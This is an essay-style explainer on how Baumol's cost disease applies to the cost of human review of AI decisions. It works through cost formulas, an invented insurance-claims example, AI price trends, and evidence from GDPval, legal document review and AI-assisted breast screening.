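# Baumol's cost disease and the cost of human review of AI decisions

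## Baumol's cost disease and what human review of AI decisions involves

Baumol's cost disease, also called the Baumol effect, is the tendency for work to become more expensive relative to everything else when its productivity barely grows, because pay for that work keeps up with pay in work that grows more productive. It is named after William J. Baumol, an American economist who developed the idea in the 1960s with William G. Bowen while they were studying why theatres, orchestras and dance companies so often ran short of money.

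The idea applies to human review of AI decisions, in which a person checks an AI system's decision, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. An AI system can approve a loan or remove an abusive message for less money each year, but a person who checks the decision still has to read the file. If the check takes as long as before while the AI's part gets cheaper, review becomes the expensive part, and a firm looking for savings will try to cut it.

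### How the cost disease works

Labour productivity is the amount people produce per hour of work. It rises when workers get better machines or someone finds a quicker method. In *Performing Arts* (1966), Baumol and Bowen put its growth across the economy at roughly 2 per cent a year over the previous half-century, and saw little room for such growth in live concerts. Their best-known example, reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Its four players together need three hours of labour to perform it, and no one has found a way to perform it live with much less.

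Suppose, using invented figures, that a cellist and a factory worker both earn $20 an hour, and the factory worker makes one radio an hour. The labour in a radio costs $20 and the labour in a performance costs $60, so a performance costs as much as three radios. If factory productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, after 35 years the worker makes two radios an hour, and the factory can pay $40 an hour with the same labour cost per radio. The quartet's performance still takes three hours of labour. A cellist who could earn $40 elsewhere has a reason to leave, so the ensemble has to raise pay to keep its players. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* singles out this step in its account of the theory. At $40 an hour the performance costs $120, or six radios. After another 35 years it costs twelve, although the quartet is no less efficient than before.

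Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the example into a general model. He divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour grows steadily, and a "nonprogressive" one, which later writers usually call stagnant, where it does not. Write L₁ and L₂ for the hours of labour in the stagnant and progressive sectors, a and b for their starting productivity, g for the growth rate and T for the number of years:

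- stagnant output = a × L₁
- progressive output = b × L₂ × e^(gT)

Both sectors pay the same wage, which starts at W and grows at rate g. Dividing the wage bill by output gives the labour cost per unit, which is W × e^(gT) / a in the stagnant sector and rises indefinitely, and W / b in the progressive sector and stays constant. The ratio of the two is (b / a) × e^(gT), because the wage cancels out. If money wages had stayed flat, the performance would still have cost $60 while radios got cheaper, and the gap would have grown at the same rate. So the result depends on the two sectors paying the same wage, and it does not matter much whether that wage is rising. Baumol concluded that relative costs in the stagnant sector must rise "cumulatively and without limit" unless employers there could somehow seal off their labour market, which he thought most unlikely.

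Baumol allowed that wages in one activity may trail those in another for a time, but he did not expect the gap to last unless the activity was dying out. New Music USA says musicians' pay hardly keeps up with that of other skilled workers and attributes this to their dedication. People who like the work will accept less pay, which slows the rise in wages but does not stop it.

Baumol argued that whether work is stagnant depends on what the buyer is paying for. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours went into it, so the manufacturer can cut them. In teaching, people judge quality partly by the labour itself, and parents object when a class grows to fifty pupils. He called the difference a matter of degree. Retailing, one of his examples of stagnant work, had recently raised its output per hour through self-service, supermarkets and prewrapped goods. He expected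 such gains to come occasionally rather than compound year after year as they do in manufacturing.

As stagnant work becomes more expensive, its future depends on how buyers respond. If they keep dividing their spending between the two sectors in the same proportion, the stagnant sector's share of output shrinks towards zero. If they keep buying the same mix of goods, the stagnant sector absorbs more and more of the workforce. Baumol counted higher education among the things people go on buying. He thought fine restaurants, made-to-measure clothes and hand-worked furniture were becoming small luxury trades, or would do so. He also saw a risk that quality would fall, because amateurs would take over some of the work that professionals had become too expensive to do.

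### How well the theory fits the record

Baumol did not try to document his illustrations with data in 1967. The economist William Nordhaus later tested the theory on the whole American economy in *Baumol's Diseases* (2006). Using industry figures for 1948 to 2001, he found that industries with slower productivity growth also had faster-rising prices and slower-growing output. In the version he published in 2008, when an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly than another's, its prices rose about one point a year faster. Over 53 years, a gap of that size makes the slower industry's product roughly 70 per cent more expensive relative to the other's.

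That nearly one-for-one link is what we would expect if pay moves together across industries and buyers receive most of the savings in the fast ones. If each industry's pay had followed its own productivity, slow industries would have paid badly and their prices would not have risen much faster than others. Nordhaus also found that output grew more slowly in slow industries, by about three-quarters of a point a year for each point of productivity growth they lacked. On average, people bought relatively less of what had become relatively expensive. These are averages over whole industries, so they don't show how much of the rising cost of any one service comes from the cost disease.

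Economists have argued about that most in the case of universities. In a 2012 working paper, *Baumol and Bowen Cost Effects in Research Universities*, revised in 2017, Martin, Hill and Waters compared the cost disease with a rival theory by H. R. Bowen (not the Bowen who wrote about quartets), which holds that universities raise all the money they can and then spend all of it. They used data on 137 public and about 60 private American research universities for selected years between 1987 and 2011. They estimated how cost per student changed with salaries and benefits, staffing, revenue and governance, after allowing for fixed differences between universities and for changes common to all of them in a given year. From these estimates they split the rise in cost into a part caused by outside wages and a part caused by the universities' own decisions.

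The cost disease and the universities' own decisions both raised costs. The universities' decisions raised them more, both before and after the financial crisis, though the statistical support is weaker for the later period. In earlier papers, Martin and Hill estimated that public research universities had at least two dollars of voluntary cost increases for every dollar of involuntary ones, and private research universities at least three. By those estimates, the cost disease accounts for at most a third of the increase at the public universities and a quarter at the private ones.

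In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), Helland and Tabarrok concluded that the rising cost of labour explains the rising cost of education. They observed that administration took about 16 per cent of spending at public colleges throughout 1980 to 2014, while the share spent on buildings and their upkeep fell. This is hard to reconcile with the popular view that costs rose because colleges hired too many administrators and built amenities such as climbing walls. In American public schools, real spending on instruction per teacher rose 2.6-fold between 1950 and 2013, and about nine-tenths of that spending is teachers' pay and benefits.

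The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A steady administrative share shows that administration did not grow faster than the rest of the university, but a university that spends everything it raises could also keep that share steady by expanding every department at the same rate. Helland and Tabarrok's own figures show more teachers per hundred pupils than in 1950. Someone chose to buy those extra hours of teaching, and the cost disease concerns only the price of an hour. The same distinction applies to the review of AI decisions, where a firm's bill can grow because reviewers cost more or because the firm has ordered more reviewing.

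### What human review involves

Lawyers and policymakers usually discuss this work under the phrase "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define that as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They adopt the definition because most regulators think that way, but criticise it for hiding the many other ways in which people shape such systems. The definition does usefully separate two jobs with very different costs. An engineer who watches error rates for a whole system does roughly the same amount of work whether it makes a thousand decisions or a million, while the work of a reviewer who opens individual cases grows with the number of cases reviewed.

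People can review individual AI decisions before they take effect, afterwards, or when somebody complains. Code is a simple example of review beforehand. An AI system writes a change to a company's software, and an engineer reads it and accepts it, sends it back or rejects it. The change can't reach customers until the engineer accepts it, so slow review delays the release.

A benefits agency might instead review AI decisions after they take effect. Its AI system decides claims for housing support, and the payments go out at once. A caseworker then reopens some of the files, compares each decision with the rules and corrects any mistakes. The agency decides how many files to reopen, and it can change that number without any claimant noticing.

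When people can appeal AI decisions, the number of human reviews depends on how many people appeal. If a social network's model removes a post and the person who wrote it objects, a moderator reads the post and either restores it or confirms the removal. The network pays for a review of each objection, though it can reduce the number of objections by making it harder to object. Appeals don't correct wrong removals that nobody contests.

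The people who review AI decisions differ greatly in training, and so in what their time costs. Engineers who can judge a code change, moderators, and doctors who check an AI system's reading of a brain scan work in different labour markets, so any claim about "reviewers' pay" covers several occupations.

Organisations employ reviewers partly because the law requires it. Crootof and colleagues, citing a survey by Ben Green, report that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. A firm may also keep a person in the process because liability rules favour it, or because a decision with a human signature is harder to challenge. However, Crootof and colleagues list liability rules among the factors that discourage human involvement as well as those that encourage it. Some firms would pay for review even if no law encouraged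 it, because a bad code change or a mistaken payment costs them money.

Crootof and colleagues also sort the roles that regulators may have in mind for the human reviewer. Some are corrective, such as catching errors or bias. Others concern the dignity of the person subject to the decision, having someone to hold accountable, or friction, which means slowing the process down. These roles differ in what the buyer is paying for, which is Baumol's question. When a reviewer is there to catch errors, the labour is a means to an end, and a tool that caught the same errors in half the time would be pure gain, as it would be in an air-conditioner factory. When the purpose is for a human being to listen to a claimant, or for a drastic step to take a while, the reviewer's time is part of the service, and cutting it is more like playing the quartet with three musicians. Review is therefore inherently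 stagnant in some roles, and in others only until the tools improve.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case that the cost disease threatens human review runs as follows:

1. The cost of the machine's part of each decision keeps falling.
2. The time a person needs to review a decision does not fall.
3. Reviewers' pay rises with pay in the wider economy.
4. Review therefore comes to dominate the cost of a decision, and this invites firms to cut it.

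Baumol compared two separate products, a performance and a manufactured good, whereas here the cheap AI decision and the expensive human review are parts of the same product, a case economists call asymptotic stagnancy. The music business offers a small precedent. New Music USA points out that when recording equipment was very expensive, it hardly mattered to the budget whether a label was paying a four-piece band or an eighty-piece orchestra. As studios got cheaper, the players' pay became a larger share of what the label was risking, even if it didn't rise.

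The fourth premise also makes two different kinds of claim. The first, that review comes to dominate the cost, follows by arithmetic from suitable figures for the machine and the reviewer. The second, that firms then cut review, is a claim about behaviour. Baumol's model does not settle it, since in his account people give up some stagnant services as they get more expensive and keep paying for others. The example of the universities cannot settle it either, because non-profit institutions face little outside pressure to keep costs down, while a competitive firm that ignores its costs may not survive.

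Any of the four could fail while the others hold. For instance, reviewers might get much faster, or their pay might stagnate while the machine's costs kept falling. The four therefore need to be tested one at a time, starting with the arithmetic of a single decision.

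## Why review takes a growing share of the cost of each decision

An organisation that uses AI to make decisions pays for each one in two parts. It pays c for the AI system's work, which includes running the system again when an attempt fails and any tools or databases the system uses. It also pays people to check the results. If one review takes t hours and an hour of a reviewer's time costs w, a review costs t × w. Organisations that review only a share r of their decisions can spread that cost over all of them, so review adds r × t × w to the average decision. The cost of one decision, u, is therefore

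u = c + r × t × w

and review's share of that cost, s, is

s = r × t × w / u

The hourly cost w is everything the organisation pays to have a reviewer at work for an hour, including taxes and office space, so it is higher than the wage. The formula leaves out system-wide monitoring, because its cost hardly depends on the number of decisions. It also leaves out losses from wrong decisions that get through, so a low u does not mean the organisation is deciding well.

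### One million claims a year

Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer receives one million claims a year. An AI system decides every claim and a person checks every decision, so r is 1. A check takes 3 minutes, or a twentieth of an hour, and an hour of a reviewer's time costs $40, so each review costs $2.00. The AI system's part also costs $2.00 at first. Each claim then costs $4.00 to decide, and half of that goes to review. Over the year the insurer spends $4 million, and its reviewers work 50,000 hours. Now let the AI system get ten times cheaper, and then ten times cheaper again:

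| Machine cost (c) | Review cost (r × t × w) | Cost of a claim (u) | Review's share (s) | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | 50% | $4.00 million |
| $0.20 | $2.00 | $2.20 | 91% | $2.20 million |
| $0.02 | $2.00 | $2.02 | 99% | $2.02 million |

In every row, reviewers take 3 minutes per claim and cost the insurer $2 million a year. Review's share of the total cost rises because the machine's cost falls.

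Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for s by r × t × w shows why the share always ends up near 100 per cent:

s = 1 / (1 + c / (r × t × w))

As c falls towards zero, so does c / (r × t × w), and s approaches 1. This is true for any fixed values of r, t and w above zero. Their size only affects how soon it happens. Review passes half of the cost when c falls below r × t × w, and nine-tenths when c falls below a ninth of that. If the insurer checked only one claim in twenty, review would add an average of 10 cents per claim. That would be less than 5 per cent of the total if the machine cost $2.00 per claim, and 83 per cent if it cost 2 cents.

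Review's share rises while the cost of a decision falls. In the bottom row of the table, the insurer pays about half as much per claim as it used to and gets the same checking. Performances by Baumol's string quartet, by contrast, became more expensive relative to radios every year. The insurer's problem is that further savings on the machine are worth very little. When review takes half of the cost, halving the machine cost makes a claim 25 per cent cheaper. When review takes 99 per cent, halving it saves one cent out of $2.02, while shortening each review by a minute saves 67 cents. For small changes, a 1 per cent fall in c lowers u by (1 − s) per cent. An insurer that wants to keep cutting its costs eventually has to lower r, t or w.

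Reviewers' pay stayed at $40 an hour throughout, so the rising share does not depend on the cost disease in Baumol's original sense. Wage growth does raise the total cost. If the wage w grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years, it reaches $48.76 and a review costs $2.44. With the machine at 2 cents, a claim then costs $2.46, and the insurer pays about $440,000 a year more than it would at the old wage. Review's share barely moves, because it was already 99 per cent. If the machine cost had stayed at $2.00, ten years of wage growth would have raised review's share only from 50 to 55 per cent.

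When the machine cost falls while wages rise, the cost of a claim first falls and later rises. Suppose the machine cost falls by 40 per cent a year while the wage w grows by 2 per cent a year. A claim costs $4.00 at the start and $2.55 after three years. The cost reaches its lowest point, about $2.35, after six years. By the tenth year it is back up to $2.45 and growing almost as fast as wages. Data from only the first few years would make claims handling look like a progressive activity, although it later behaves like a stagnant one.

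### Asymptotic stagnancy and the computing precedent

Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985) named this pattern asymptotic stagnancy in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*. It arises when an activity uses its progressive and stagnant parts in roughly fixed proportions. Their leading example was computing, which most people at the time would have called the most progressive activity.

Baumol restated the argument in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*. As the price of computer hardware collapsed, a growing share of what organisations spent on computing went to work that people did by hand, such as writing software and maintaining machines. He wrote that "some estimates" put this labour at perhaps 20 per cent of computing budgets at the start of the 1970s and some 80 per cent at the end. He concluded that computing would become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and that firms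 would then use less of it than they otherwise would. A factory might, for instance, buy a few extra machines instead of using a computer to schedule the ones it had.

The idea that software takes a growing share of computing costs is the closest historical parallel to the argument about review, and it was already popular in computing when Baumol took it up. The Shape of Code's blog article *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023) traces it to a graph that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1973. Boehm projected that software would take 90 per cent of data-processing budgets by 1985. His supporting examples came from the military and the space programme, and included a US Air Force estimate that it was spending three times as much on software as on hardware.

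Boehm's curve and Baumol's figures don't agree well. A formula that The Shape of Code fitted to the curve puts software at about 69 per cent of budgets in 1970, whereas Baumol estimated labour's share that year at 20 per cent. The two did not measure exactly the same thing, and military projects may have differed from ordinary business computing, but a gap of almost 50 percentage points suggests that nobody had good figures for the starting point.

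In 1982 Harvey Cragon pointed out that in several large computing markets the split between hardware and software had barely changed since the early 1970s. He thought Boehm's figures described only projects in which an organisation pays for a new system that it will install once. When many buyers share the same software, the cost of writing it can be a small part of each buyer's budget. A year later Werner Frank, who had made a similar forecast in 1968, called the idea a myth and accepted part of the blame. Other forecasters postponed the date to 1990.

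Data on company budgets support the sceptics. *An Economic Analysis of Information Systems Budgets* (Gurbaxani, Kraemer and Vitalari, 1996) describes earlier work by Gurbaxani and Mendelson on the total computing expenditure of American corporations from 1976 to 1984. Spending grew exponentially, but the ratio of hardware to software effort stayed constant. Those years include the last part of the decade in which labour's share was supposed to have quadrupled. The 1996 paper also reports its own survey of 43 large companies' 1990 budgets, in which staff took an average of 38 per cent, hardware 29 per cent and bought software about 7 per cent.

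Mithas, Han and Krishnan, in *On the Economies of Scale and Budget Allocations in Information Technology Services*, repeated the exercise with data from 378 large American firms for 1999 to 2003. Staff took about 32 per cent of the budget and hardware 18 per cent, and over those five years the firms moved money from staff towards hardware. Staff cost more relative to hardware than in the 1990 survey, but the two surveys covered different firms and used different categories, so they can't establish a trend. Both also understate labour, because payments to outside contractors, such as those who run data centres, don't count as personnel even though much of the money goes on the contractors' staff. Still, the budgets were nowhere near the 90 per cent that Boehm had forecast, although hardware became far cheaper over the whole period.

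Baumol's arithmetic was correct, but it assumes that the proportions of machine and labour stay fixed, and computing departments changed them. As hardware got cheaper, they used it to save programmers' time. Gurbaxani and colleagues cite a 1984 study at IBM that found that cutting a computer's average response time from 2 seconds to a quarter of a second doubled what programmers got done. Companies also began to run data centres with almost nobody in them.

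Both escape routes have counterparts in the review of AI decisions. An insurer could spend some of its savings on software that helps reviewers read faster, or on a second AI system that picks out the claims worth reading. Either way, it would use more machinery and less labour, as the computing departments did. Cragon's point about sharing costs applies less well, because a thousand companies can share one program, but a reviewer has to read each claimant's file separately.

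### When spending moves to the slow part

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is 0, producers use the inputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost. If σ is 1, each input's share of spending stays the same when relative prices change. When an input becomes relatively expensive, its share of spending rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1.

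Gurbaxani and Mendelson used this to explain their figures. With fixed proportions, labour's share of computing budgets should have risen along an S-shaped curve as hardware got cheaper. Instead it stayed constant, as it should with an elasticity of 1. But a constant share across the whole economy does not prove that each company could swap labour for hardware freely. Gurbaxani and colleagues cite the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed that a group of firms can look flexible in total even when each one uses fixed proportions.

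The claims example can show how much σ matters. Start again with $2.00 for the machine and $2.00 for review, and let machine work get 100 times cheaper while the insurer looks for the cheapest way to decide claims equally well. If σ is the same at all prices, the ratio of review spending to machine spending becomes 100^(1 − σ), which gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Review's share of the cost | Human review time per average claim |
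|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 3 minutes |
| 0.3 | 96% | 2 minutes 16 seconds |
| 0.5 | 91% | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 1 | 50% | 18 seconds |
| 1.5 | 9% | about 1 second |

At an elasticity of 1, review's share of the cost has not changed, but the average claim gets 18 seconds of human attention instead of 3 minutes. The insurer might do this by sending one claim in ten to a reviewer. The cost share is therefore a poor guide to how much checking people still do, because it can stay the same when review is cut sharply and be close to 100 per cent when review is not cut at all.

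The value of σ for AI decisions and human review is unknown, but there is evidence on machines and labour in general. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a long list of tasks, each done by a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. Every task has to get done, and they call the tasks weak links because producing a great deal of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Their main calculations set σ between tasks at 0.3.

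In a simplified version with two tasks and a σ of 0.5, output is 1 / (1/M + 1/H), where M is the units of one task done by a machine and H is the units of the other done by a person. With one unit of each, output is 0.5. Raising M to 100 while H stays at 1 lifts output only to 0.99, and no amount of machine work could lift it above 1. Similarly, the insurer's 50,000 hours of reviewing cover a million claims at 3 minutes each, and a faster AI system would not let them cover two million.

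Jones and Tonetti took their value of 0.3 from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. The average in a survey of that literature is 0.3, and two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because the estimates cover cases where a machine takes over a whole task from people. Including those cases makes the economy look more flexible than it is when the division of tasks is fixed.

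They also found that the share of income paid to computers in the American private business sector has fallen since the late 1990s, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s and computers are in use almost everywhere. The share rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0 per cent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected if σ is below 1. The late-1990s rise doesn't fit this pattern, which appears only over a longer period. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains the pattern by noting that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

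This evidence and the budget surveys concern different pairs of inputs, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though computing departments behaved as if σ were about 1 or even higher. A computing department can often replace an hour of a programmer's time with more hardware, but the economy as a whole cannot so easily replace its other inputs with computers. For AI decisions and reviewers, σ probably depends on the reviewer's role. It might be fairly high if the reviewer's job is to catch errors, since a better AI checker could also do that. If a law requires a person to look at every claim, σ is close to 0, and the simple formula with fixed r and t describes the insurer's costs quite well.

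In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can also take over a task completely. The task then stops holding back output and improves as fast as machines do. If an AI system did the whole review of a claim, human review's share of the cost would be zero.

### How fast the machine's part gets cheaper

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that c is falling. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, so c is roughly the number of tokens used per decision times the price per token, plus the cost of any tools. A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower c, because newer systems often use many more tokens to work through a problem before they answer.

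The fastest estimated price declines come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues there found that the price per token of the cheapest model able to reach a given test score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. In 2026 Emberson and Roodman extended the method to the cost of completing a task, which also depends on the number of tokens used, and estimated that this cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

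Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found slower declines. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time, and estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on difficult science questions and 12 on competition mathematics. On a test of repairing software the estimate was also close to 5, but it rested on 13 data points, and the margin of error ranged from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half. They attribute the gap with Epoch's earlier results partly to their counting of tokens and partly to the period, since their data miss the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

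Their results also varied with the difficulty of the work. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Deciding a routine insurance claim may be closer to the easy questions, where a cheap model was already good enough and its price had less room to fall.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the market more broadly. It combines about 21,000 list prices with a single capability score for each model, estimated from many tests, to measure how the price of a token changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year. AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model by much and instead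 release a better one at a similar price, so customers benefit mainly by switching.

Even the 40 per cent is uncertain. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when important new models entered the data. From January to July 2026 prices at constant capability did not fall, although the margin of error allows for a moderate change in either direction. Zhu also found signs that answers to some of the tests had leaked into the models' training data, which would make newer models look more capable than they are. When he left those tests out, the estimated fall slowed to about 29 per cent a year and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. His figures are also list prices, so they miss any discounts that large customers negotiate.

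Zhu could not establish any decline, at constant quality, in the cost of a completed task, which is closer to c. This is weak evidence against Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall, because his token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest options in their data, and he had to apply a single measurement from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. He says he cannot test their result with these figures.

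For the insurer, these rates lead to very different timetables. Starting from $2.00, the machine cost would take this long to reach the lower rows of the first table:

| Rate at which c falls | Years until c is $0.20 (review's share 91%) | Years until c is $0.02 (review's share 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5- to 10-fold a year | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| 40% a year | 4.5 | 9 |
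| 7% a year | over 30 | over 60 |

The first two rows suit an insurer that keeps switching to the cheapest model that can do the job, and the last row suits one that stays with the same model. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to Epoch's method, and found that it fell by 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. So even a customer who kept switching might have saved much less in 2025 and 2026 than the earlier estimates suggest. The machine does get cheaper for a fixed task, but the rate is so uncertain that review might take two years or ten to dominate the insurer's costs.

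### When the machine stays expensive

Organisations don't always keep the task fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. The cost rose because small improvements at the top can require far more computing. If the price of a token falls 10-fold but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as many tokens, the answer costs 10 times as much. In their most extreme example, from late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model in its most thorough setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI.

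Suppose an AI agent works for a long time on one large job, such as rebuilding part of a company's software. The agent's run costs $3,000, and an engineer then spends two hours reviewing the result at $100 an hour. Review is about 6 per cent of the $3,200 total. A manager trying to save money would look at the agent first, because halving its cost would save $1,500, while removing the review entirely would save $200. Review would reach half of the total cost only if the agent's run became 15 times cheaper or the engineer needed 30 hours.

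Whether this lasts depends on what the company does as prices fall. If the cost of a given piece of work falls 5-fold a year and the company keeps giving the agent the same job, after one year the run costs $600 and review makes up 25 per cent of the total. After two years the run costs $120 and review makes up 63 per cent. Review's share of the cost rises as it did for the claims, although the run cost started higher.

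The company might instead use the savings to give the agent bigger jobs, and keep spending $3,000 on each run. If the engineer can still review the result in two hours, review's share of the cost stays at 6 per cent. But after two years the agent would produce 25 times as much work for the same money. If the engineer has to read all of it with the same care, the review takes 50 hours and costs $5,000, and its share is again 63 per cent. Bigger jobs keep the share down only if review time grows more slowly than the amount of work to review, or if the work becomes more expensive because the company insists on the best model available.

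## Review's measured share of cost

The insurer's costs are invented. In studies with real figures, human review accounts for between less than a tenth and almost all of the cost, and much of the spread comes from what each study counts. The formula u = c + r × t × w covers only the machine and the reviewer. Organisations also pay to redo work that fails a check, to connect the software to their own systems and, in medicine, to follow up false alarms. Leaving these costs out makes review's share larger.

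Review's share of working time can differ from its share of cost, because people's hours cost different amounts and the software also costs money. If a reviewer puts in 80 per cent of the hours on a report, review may account for more or less than 80 per cent of the bill.

### Professional tasks in GDPval

The fullest accounts come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test published by OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks covering 44 occupations. Many of the tasks involve spreadsheets, slide decks or other files. Other experts in the same occupation then compared each model's result with a professional's, with neither labelled.

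On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, a professional working alone needed 404 minutes on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's result. At median American wages, the work cost $361 and the review $86. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about 76 cents a task, 474 times less than paying the professional.

If we count only the model and the reviewer, review takes 99 per cent of the cost, the same as in the bottom row of the insurer's table. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless described the models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts this claim with the study's own much smaller savings. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the comparison covers only the cost of running the model and omits the time people spend writing the instructions, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of their work.

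Most of GPT-5's results also failed to beat the professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what a task costs if an expert reviews the result and does the whole task by hand when it is not good enough. Write p for the share of results that pass and h for the cost of doing the task by hand:

cost of a task = c + t × w + (1 − p) × h

GPT-5's result won 39 per cent of the comparisons, so p is 0.39. They also considered an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one passes, which takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 2.6. The savings in the bottom row are theirs, and the other figures follow from their averages:

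| Cost of one task with GPT-5 | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $0.76 | $1.95 |
| Expert review | $86.00 | $220.51 |
| Redoing the task by hand | $220.21 | none |
| Total | $306.97 | $222.46 |
| Review's share | 28% | 99% |
| Saving against working alone | 1.18-fold | 1.63-fold |

When the model gets one attempt, redoing failed work is the largest cost, at 72 per cent of the total. With repeated attempts, nobody does the task by hand, and review accounts for almost all of the cost. Repeated attempts are also cheaper, because each one costs $87 including review and has a 39 per cent chance of avoiding $361 of work. The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to pass, though a model that misunderstands a task may fail it every time. Patwardhan and colleagues think the calculation understates the savings from using the model,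 since an expert can improve the instructions after a failure and gets quicker at reviewing with practice.

An attempt costs $87 and saves $361 if it passes, so by the same formula the model is worth using only when more than about 24 per cent of results pass. GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5 per cent of its comparisons, so using it for one attempt cost more than working alone, although running it cost only about 7 cents a task.

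These figures probably overstate the cost of redoing work. When other experts re-examined a sample of the results that had lost to a professional's, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker, and rated about 29 per cent bad or catastrophic. If an expert redid only 29 per cent of the losing results, redoing would cost about $64 a task instead of $220. The total would fall to about $151 a task, and review would account for 57 per cent of it.

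The 109 minutes may be too high or too low. Software timed the experts while they ranked unlabelled results and wrote out their reasons. Someone checking a single draft at work could skip the ranking, but might take more care because they would have to answer for mistakes. The study also leaves out review of the professional's own work, which supervisors often check, so it makes working alone look cheaper than it is.

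Models have since become much better at these tasks. OpenAI reported a score of 84.9 per cent when it announced GPT-5.5 in 2026, but that score includes ties as well as wins, while the formula in the 2025 study counts only wins, so the two rates don't match exactly. If p were 0.849 and all the other costs stayed at their 2025 level, a task would cost about $141 with one attempt, and review would make up 61 per cent of that. The price of the model would hardly change this share, which would still be 57 per cent at $10 a run.

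So review's share of the cost can rise even if the machine gets no cheaper, because a better model leaves less work to redo. Lijo shows that if an expert spends 109 minutes on every result, even a model that never failed could make the expert at most 3.6 times faster. By the same reasoning, the cost could fall at most 4.2-fold.

### Legal document review

Lawyers were paying for large amounts of review well before language models arrived. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The other side must find, convert and filter the files, then read them to decide which are relevant and which it may withhold, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

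RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012) broke down the cost of this process for electronic documents. Eight very large companies each chose at least five cases they considered typical, and 57 cases had usable data. In the typical case, review took about 73 per cent of the cost, processing 19 per cent and collection 8 per cent. Outside law firms received about 70 per cent of the money. RAND warned that neither the companies nor the cases were a representative sample.

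These lawyers made the decisions themselves, after software had reduced the number of documents, rather than reviewing an AI system's decisions. The budget resembles the one Baumol and colleagues described for computing, but RAND measured it only once, so we can't tell from its figures whether review's share had been growing.

They do allow a rough estimate of what happens when software takes over some of the reading. In predictive coding, which was new at the time, lawyers classify a sample of documents and the software scores the rest by how well they match. The lawyers correct it on further samples until its scores settle, then read mainly the documents it has picked out. RAND cited one study in which this would have saved about 80 per cent of the lawyers' hours.

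In a $100,000 case with the typical split, review costs $73,000. An 80 per cent cut would reduce that to $14,600 and the cost of the whole case to $41,600, so review's share would fall from 73 to 35 per cent. The study left out the software supplier's charges. If they came to $10,000, review's share would be 28 per cent and the case would cost $51,600, still roughly half the original total.

In this example, review's share falls because the lawyers read fewer documents (a lower r in the formula), although they are no cheaper and read no faster. None of the eight companies was using predictive coding for review when RAND interviewed them. Some lawyers doubted that it could find every relevant document or recognise confidential ones. RAND's 73 per cent therefore measures review without predictive coding, and it would be a mistake to apply it to firms whose software now reads the documents first.

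### Breast-cancer screening

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). An AI system can replace one of them, or score the images for risk so that only the higher-risk ones go to two radiologists.

MASAI, the first large randomised trial of this approach, took the second route. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), researchers in Sweden assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-assisted screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That gives an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Screening also detected more cancers in the AI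 group, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The 44 per cent is a reduction in readings, and the money saved also depends on the price of the software.

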